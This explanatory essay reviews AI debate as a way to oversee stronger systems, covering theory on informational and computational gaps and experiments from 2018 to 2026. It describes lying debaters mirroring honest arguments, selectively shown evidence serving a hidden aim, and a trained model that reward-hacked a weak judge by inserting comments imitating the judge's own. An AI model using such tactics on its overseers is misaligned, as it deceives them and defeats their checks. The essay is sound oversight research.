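Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked whether a file of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. Alice writes down whether the count so far is odd or even after each bit, and Bob names a step where she went wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the step and three more: Alice's previous entry, the file's bit at that step and her new entry. For every problem that debate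 with a polynomial-time judge can decide, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In this model, the debaters have unlimited computation and the judge can look up the true value of any bit in the file. The model has no separate queries to human judgment, and the paper leaves open how many of those a debate would need.

### Mirroring

All of these protocols end with a question that the judge can answer directly. Now suppose the debate is about whether the number in the sealed envelope is odd, and both debaters have seen the number but the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues remark that debating a coin toss, a similar case, is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

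Alice argues for "odd" and Bob for "even". If the number is odd, Bob can say what he would honestly have said if it were even. If it is even, Alice can say what she would honestly have said if it were odd. The judge then hears the same debate in both cases. Suppose the judge answers "odd" 70% of the time after hearing this debate. The judge will be right 70% of the time when the number is odd and 30% of the time when it is even, which averages to 50% if the two are equally likely.

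This limit does not depend on the judge's computing power or the length of the debate. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the liar can copy the honest answers there too. If three quarters of such slips have odd numbers, the judge can be right 75% of the time by always answering "odd", but could have done that without a debate.

*Debate is efficient with your time* uses a version of this argument in a proof. If the answer depends on every bit of a file, for each bit there are two possible files that differ only there and have opposite answers. If the real file is the first, an honest debater argues from it and a liar argues as if it were the second. Their transcript fits both files, so a judge who does not read that bit must be wrong about one of them. The judge's procedure must therefore be able to read nearly every bit, even though it reads only a few in any one debate. For a million-bit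 file, the judge needs at least about 17 queries, even if it may choose them at random and be wrong a third of the time.

Mirroring works under two conditions. The liar must be able to produce whatever an honest debater could have produced if the hidden fact were different, and the judge must have no data of its own that depend on that fact.

### Evidence that a liar cannot copy

Suppose a camera the judge trusts photographed the slip and digitally signed the picture. The honest debater can show the picture, but the liar would need a signed picture of a different number. The judge must still trust that nobody put a false slip in front of the camera.

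A cryptographic hash can serve the same purpose. Suppose an honest person wrote a long random string beside the number before sealing the envelope, and published a hash of both. The honest debater reads out the number and the string, and the judge checks that they give the published hash. To support a different number, the liar must find a string that gives the same hash when combined with that number.

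If the string is much longer than the hash, many such strings almost certainly exist, for both odd and even numbers. So the hash does not determine the answer, and a judge who has only the hash is missing data by the entropy test. The debate can still settle the question, because a liar with limited computation cannot find one of the other strings. With unlimited computation the liar could, and mirroring would work again. Signatures depend on the same kind of limit, since a liar with enough computation could forge them.

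A lie can also take a lot of computation to construct, because it has to fit many other facts. Suppose Bob falsely says that a warehouse was empty last Tuesday, and the judge has its electricity bills, delivery times and staff rota. An honest debater can describe what happened, but Bob has to invent a story that fits all the records. Under cross-examination, separate copies of Bob must also give the same details. If he can't work out a consistent story in time, the judge can catch him. But this protection is weaker than a hash. The designer of a hash can make it longer to keep up with faster computers, whereas a more capable AI system may become better at inventing stories. And if the records fit both accounts equally well, the judge can't use them to tell who is lying.

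The judge may also be able to order a measurement. Suppose there are 1,000 sealed envelopes, each containing a number, and the judge wants the total. If the debaters have seen every number, they can narrow a disagreement about the total to a single envelope by halving the set ten times, and the judge opens that one. Without the debaters, the judge would have to open all 1,000. The judge must be able to open any of the envelopes, though. If the debaters knew that envelope 612 would stay sealed, a liar could put the whole error there.

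### When silence gives the answer away

Economists distinguish evidence that people can hide but not falsify from claims that nobody can check. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies the first kind using a model of a seller who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them.

Suppose the number on the slip is a quality score from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible. The seller can show the slip or keep it hidden. If the buyer assumed that a hidden score was average, sellers with high scores would show theirs, and the buyer would have to lower the estimate for hidden slips.

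| Buyer's estimate for a hidden slip | Scores that the seller would rather show | Scores still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5 to 8 | 1 to 4 |
| 2.5 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

A buyer who follows this reasoning to the end assumes that a hidden slip has a 1 on it. Every seller with a higher score then shows it, so the buyer always learns the score, even with no opponent to challenge the seller.

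But the buyer has to know that the seller has a slip to show. Suppose half of all sellers have none, regardless of their product's quality. Sellers with a score of 1, 2 or 3 can then stay silent and pass for sellers without a slip, and the buyer's best estimate after silence is about 3.8. An opponent with access to the same slip can fix this. If it wants a low estimate, it will show any score below the buyer's estimate, and the seller will show any score above it.

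Gentzkow and Kamenica credit the general condition to Milgrom and Roberts, who showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that the parties reveal all their information if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Competition is not generally enough if the decision maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge. An overseer of advanced AI systems may well be in this position, since it may not know what evidence a system has or what the system is trying to achieve.

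Adding a second party can even do harm. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that if disclosing evidence is costly, each party may disclose less when the other discloses more, and the receiver can end up worse off. If hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, more disclosure by one party can encourage the other to disclose more.

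Now suppose nobody can check the slip. A seller who always wants a higher estimate would claim an 8 whatever the score, so the buyer learns nothing from the claim. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that unverifiable claims, known as cheap talk, can convey some information if the two parties' interests partly agree. In a standard example of their model, the hidden number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and an adviser wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 30, and the listener then estimates 65 or 15. The cutoff is 30 because an adviser who sees exactly that number wants an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either message. But debaters who care only about winning have no such shared interest with the judge.

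### True evidence, selectively shown

Even if every piece of evidence is genuine and the verdict is right, the judge can form a distorted view of something else. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the debaters argue over whether a bridge is unsafe, but one of them also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Suppose the inspection file has 100 photographs of serious damage, 90 showing damage from a storm and 10 showing damage from neglect. The debater shows five of the neglect photographs and wins. The opponent, who argues that the bridge is safe, gains nothing by showing storm damage. Milgrom's buyer could be suspicious of the seller's silence because the seller's aim was obvious, but this judge may not know that the debater has a second aim.

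The paper studies this freedom mathematically in doubly-efficient debate with a partly random oracle. The debater must report many probabilities and shifts each one slightly up or down, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. The opponent must tolerate small errors because honest estimates are never exact. If K is 1, a shift of less than 1/2,400 hardly changes the debater's chance of winning. The amount of information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift. With shifts this small, revealing the fact would take on the order of millions of rounds, so the problem mainly concerns very long debates.

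A partial remedy is to let the opponent also object to the average error over a window of recent rounds, where honest errors tend to cancel out but a constant shift remains. With a window of 10,000 rounds and K equal to 1, the opponent can catch shifts of about 1/15,000. This takes more work from the judge, who has to check the whole window.

These theorems measure how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, and in this model whatever it reveals is true. They show that a debater can send a second message without losing the debate, but they do not measure how badly a selection of photographs would mislead the judge about the bridge. The paper suggests measuring that separately, by how close the judge's beliefs come to the ones the debater wants.

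### Delegating instead of debating

Like debate, iterated amplification divides a hard question into parts, but it has no opposing debater. An AI system answers the subquestions, and a person combines the answers. The system then trains on the result and can help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues expect both methods to have similar power in theory, because a recursion of polynomial depth can also solve any problem that needs only polynomial memory.

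Amplification has the same limit in the envelope case. If nobody who answers a subquestion has data about the slip, the data processing inequality implies that combining their answers cannot reveal the number. If the AI system has seen the slip, a person can ask it for the number directly but cannot check the reply. Amplification could still help a person decide which measurement to order.

### The open problems as researchers frame them

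The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published research agendas that divide these questions by academic field. Missing computation has the most precisely stated problems. The problems in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* include whether the estimator in prover–estimator debate can manage with less computation, and whether debate can work when people are systematically wrong about some questions. In an online discussion of its plans, UK AISI's alignment team sketches a protocol for the second problem. It would assume that people are wrong about a small, unknown fraction of questions, and report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the final answer.

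The same agenda includes the problem of telling whether pieces of evidence are independent, which is partly a problem of missing data. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then ten reports say it is unsafe, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. If the reports are independent, the odds that the bridge is unsafe are about a million to one. If all ten copied the same inspector, the odds are only four to one. A judge who sees only the reports may be unable to tell these cases apart.

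UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* covers questions about what an AI system will choose to reveal, and cites Milgrom's work on disclosure and Crawford and Sobel's on cheap talk. It includes the question of which assumptions make debate fail when the systems have different aims from their overseers. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* is mostly about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and messages hidden in a model's output. Those problems concern what an overseer can detect in a system it can already examine, rather than facts that only the system has observed.

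Another open problem is how to define honesty separately from correctness. The current theorems for prover–estimator debate guarantee mostly correct answers under certain conditions, but no guarantee applies when a perfect answer isn't available. For such questions, UK AISI would like a weaker guarantee that debate returns the system's genuine best guess. For an untested protein, that would be an honest estimate of the chance that it binds.

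## Experiments with hidden evidence and with shared evidence

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AI systems that outperform their judges, but few such systems existed in 2018. In their experiment, they therefore let the debaters see something the judge could not, which in their words replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Most experiments up to 2024 did the same, so the early evidence for debate comes mostly from informational gaps, although the theory is mainly about computational ones.

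### A digit seen through a few pixels

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. With random pixels, it was right 48.2% of the time when shown four and 59.4% when shown six. In the debates, two programs with access to the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge then chose the true digit 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six.

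The programs did not use language, and both could show only real pixels. The liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, such as those in strokes that a 4 shares with a 9. It also had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar won on any wrong guess, the judge's accuracy with four pixels fell to 59.7%.

The baseline was random pixels rather than pixels all chosen by a single program. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from showing the judge more informative pixels, which does not require an opponent.

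### Stories the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate in ordinary language. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions, and were about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Two people who could read the story argued for different answers before a judge who could not. General knowledge helped the judge little because the stories were invented, and in 91% of debates the judge first gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

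The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

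In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotes in yellow, so the judge knew that those words were in the story. Suppose the question is whether a character, Mara, left her ship willingly. One debater quotes a sentence in which she walks to the airlock without looking back. The other quotes the sentence before it, in which a guard presses a pistol to her neck. The judge knows that both sentences are in the story, so the first debater, who is lying, has to explain the pistol away. Without the highlighting, the liar could deny that there was a pistol, or invent a sentence in which Mara jokes with the guard.

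The tool therefore blocks mirroring. But a genuine quote can still mislead, and the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. In a debate, the opponent has read the rest and has a reason to quote whatever the other debater left out. A consultant has no opponent to do this, and in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate and consultancy both included the tool, so the ten-point difference does not measure its effect.

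When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued alone for the right one. Adding an opponent helps little if the judge can already recognize the deception.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters. They also used QuALITY, hid the story from the judge and verified quotes. When judges had only the question and the possible answers, AI judges were 48% accurate and human judges 60%. Debate raised accuracy to 76% for AI judges and 88% for human judges, and it also did better than consultancy.

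### Hiding the article in some tasks but not others

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question two possible answers. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, and a tool checked their quotes. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Five of those six used only text, in subjects such as mathematics and logic, and the sixth also used images. The debaters were two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four language models of equal or lesser ability.

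When the article was hidden, three of the four judges did better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it read the article and answered without debate. An overseer who can get the evidence should therefore read it, at least if it is as short as these articles.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with the judge alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
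|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Gemini Pro 1.5 was both judge and debater, so the debaters' only advantage was access to the article. Debate helped it as a judge when the article was hidden and hurt it when there was no article. This suggests that debate can give a judge data it lacks even when the debaters are no better at reasoning. For the two middle judges, which were moderately weaker than the debaters, debate gave little or no benefit on the text tasks with shared evidence. On the image task, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could be the judge, debate made no significant difference.

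The strength of the debaters also mattered more when the article was hidden. In that setting, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts, while persuasiveness and accuracy both varied less on the other tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who cannot read the source depend more on what debaters tell them.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in both groups. In one version only the debaters had an article explaining the answer, and in the other nobody did. This is close to a controlled comparison, but removing the article changed both what the debaters knew and what the judge lacked. The study had no debates in which the judge could also read the article.

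### Code and puzzles in full view

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helps less on QuALITY when the judge can read the passage. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. In their own experiments, the judge had the full problem and the proposed answer.

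A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its answer without a critic. This was a fairer form of consultancy than one in which the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time, because no model was assigned an answer to defend.

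The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The problem statement and the program determine whether the program is correct, so the gap on the coding problems is computational. The puzzles are slightly less clear-cut because more than one rule can fit a few examples, but the judge had the same examples as the debaters.

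Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge that gives the same verdict every time. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of accepted answers that are right and r is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "incorrect" verdicts.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76. The difference between the judges is 10 points in accuracy and 35 points in macro-F1.

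| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone by debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |

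The two smallest changes could be due to chance. The first result in the table depends on the wording of the instructions, since a simpler prompt gave a gain of 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. A critic might, for example, name an input for which a program gives the wrong output. Tracing the program on that input is much less work than finding the input.

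Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who has seen only the proposed answer, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of summarizing it. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the critic was about as good as the judge and judges checked answers far less often once a critic had spoken.

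Those judges could have checked the objection, but they treated it as testimony, which is normally a claim about something the judge did not observe and cannot check independently. A judge who doesn't check the objection against the evidence gains no more from having that evidence than one who never had it, so a computational gap can look like an informational one.

The experiment can't show which part of the condition matters more, because it has only five pairings and both parts fail together. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers, adds a mathematics task and describes the condition instead as a minimum level of capability in the judge. But the original paper found that the judge's raw capability did not predict which pairings would benefit.

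Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that having a critic helps, but it barely tests whether a long debate can narrow a dispute to one easy step.

### Facts that are public but unfamiliar

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges had to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. One pair concerned supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements for three turns.

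Among human judges without expertise in the subject, 41.3% chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% after it. In consultancies, the figure fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and the two groups' final scores differ by only nine points. In another experiment, judges read a debate and then answered a related question that it had not covered. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

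AI judges knew much more at the start. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In further tests, the researchers told half the judges to start from a true general belief about each topic and half from a false one. Debate then helped GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but did not help the other three commercial models.

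The type of gap depends on which data we count. A person who has never read about supersonic flight cannot deduce that the United States banned it, so the gap is informational if we count only the data they have. There is no gap if we also count the data they could obtain, because a library would have the answer. The AI models had probably seen most of these facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

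But the judges had no quote-checking tool, so much of what they were told was testimony. With mirroring, a judge with no related knowledge should do no better than guessing, but the human judges probably had some. For example, anyone who has heard of Concorde has reason to doubt a debater who claims that supersonic airliners never worked. The researchers also made each debater keep to a consistent general position, which made the false side harder to defend. Claude Opus 4.5 may also lie badly because its developers trained it to be truthful. Debaters trained to win might have reduced the improvement.

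### When models train to win

In the experiments described so far, researchers prompted models to debate but did not train them to do it. In the original proposal, models train by debating, with the judge's verdict as their reward, and the theoretical guarantees concern debaters that have learned to play well. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models this way on QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. They report that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win.

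Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested training with shared evidence. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward came from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. In the debate condition, the same model also learned to act as a critic and was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge lacked only computation, because a mathematics problem determines its own answer.

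Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The model had learned to influence the judge instead, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed much closer to that peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the answers.

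The two-point difference in the peaks is small. The stability matters more in practice because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver helped further, although it had made no difference with the normal judge.

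This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train critics. A critic learned to identify wrong solutions accurately, but a critic that had to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues require a useful critic both to be better than the judge and to get the right response from the judge, and here too the second requirement was harder to meet.

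Other results with training are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues contrast their 2026 findings with those of Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, but used easier problems and restricted the debaters' reasoning. In the Wells study, solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover–estimator games, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

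### Why the results are hard to compare

Overall, debate has worked better in experiments with hidden evidence than in those with shared evidence, but the experiments also differ in many ways besides the type of gap.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | What the judge could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, 2018 | Small neural network | Random pixels | Every revealed pixel was genuine |
| Michael, 2023 | People | Consultant with an assigned answer | Quotes from the story |
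| Kenton, 2024, article hidden | Language models | Judge alone; consultant with an assigned answer | Quotes from the article |
| Kenton, 2024, nothing hidden | Language models | Judge alone; consultant with an assigned answer | Any step the judge could work through |
| Elasky, 2026 | Language models | Proposer defending its own answer | Any step the judge could work through |
| Carro, 2026 | People and language models | Judge's earlier answer; consultant with an assigned answer | Fit with general knowledge |
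| Kenton, 2026 | Language model | Training without a critic | Any step the judge could work through |

The factor in the last column may explain more of the difference than the type of gap does. A judge who cannot read the story still has a tool that checks every quote without error, while a judge of computer code has to trace the program and may make mistakes. If the judge of code had an equivalent tool, such as software that runs the program on any input a debater names, debates about code might work as well as debates about hidden stories. Debates about hidden stories might work much worse without the quote-checking tool.

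The results also depend on the comparison condition. If a judge believes a lone consultant 90% of the time, and the consultant has the wrong answer half the time, the judge can be right in at most 60% of cases. Almost any method that makes the judge more sceptical will look good by comparison.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right in 88% of questions with a hidden article and 84% of text questions without one. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong answer in a debate than in a consultancy, but they did slightly worse in a debate when the answer was right. Which method gives more correct verdicts overall therefore depends on how often the AI system is wrong.

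### Success on one gap as a guide to the other

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is the best available test of whether methods that work with hidden evidence also work with shared evidence, because the same judges faced both kinds of task. Debate helped three of the four judges when the article was hidden, but only GPT-3.5 also improved significantly on both text tasks with shared evidence. Gemini Pro 1.5 improved on one and got worse on the other. These results are weak because there were only four judges and the questions differed between the two kinds of task, but they give no reason to expect success with hidden evidence to predict success with shared evidence.

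Nobody appears to have published hidden-article results for the pairings that did well on code and puzzles in 2026. Results are inconsistent even within one type of gap. In 2023, judges who could not see the story did no better with two GPT-4 debaters than with a single GPT-4 consultant, but a year later judges did better with Khan and colleagues' AI debaters than with a consultant. The debaters' capability, their prompts and the judge's willingness to check may all matter as much as the type of gap.

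### An experiment that separates the gaps

A cleaner experiment would keep the questions, debaters and judge the same and vary the judge's data and computation separately. Suppose each question is whether the total late fees on 300 deliveries exceed $5,000. A log of the deliveries and a rule for late fees determine the answer, but finding it takes 300 small calculations. The debaters always have the log and enough time to do all the calculations.

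In the computational condition, the judge has the log but only enough time to work out ten entries. In the informational condition, the judge has plenty of time but no log, and can ask a trusted clerk for any ten entries. Either judge can therefore check any ten entries. If the debaters disagree about the total, they can narrow the dispute to a single entry by halving the log nine times, and either judge can settle it by checking that entry.

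If debate helped one of these judges much more than the other, the type of gap would matter even when both had equal opportunities to check. If it helped both equally, the earlier experiments might have had different results because of their checking tools. In both conditions, the experiment would also need to measure how well the judge does alone and with one adviser who chooses which answer to defend.

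The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose accuracy is between 60% and 70%, and the benefit of debate over a single adviser differs by 10 percentage points between the two conditions. With separate questions for each of the four groups, detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 700 questions per group. The 2024 study had 128 questions per task. Using the same questions in every group would reduce the number needed, as long as no judge remembered an earlier round.

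The experiment also needs a version of the informational condition in which the clerk answers no questions. If half the answers are "yes" and the debaters have trained to win, the judge should then do no better than chance. If debate still helps, the liar has probably not learned to lie well, and that could also explain some of the improvement in the other conditions.
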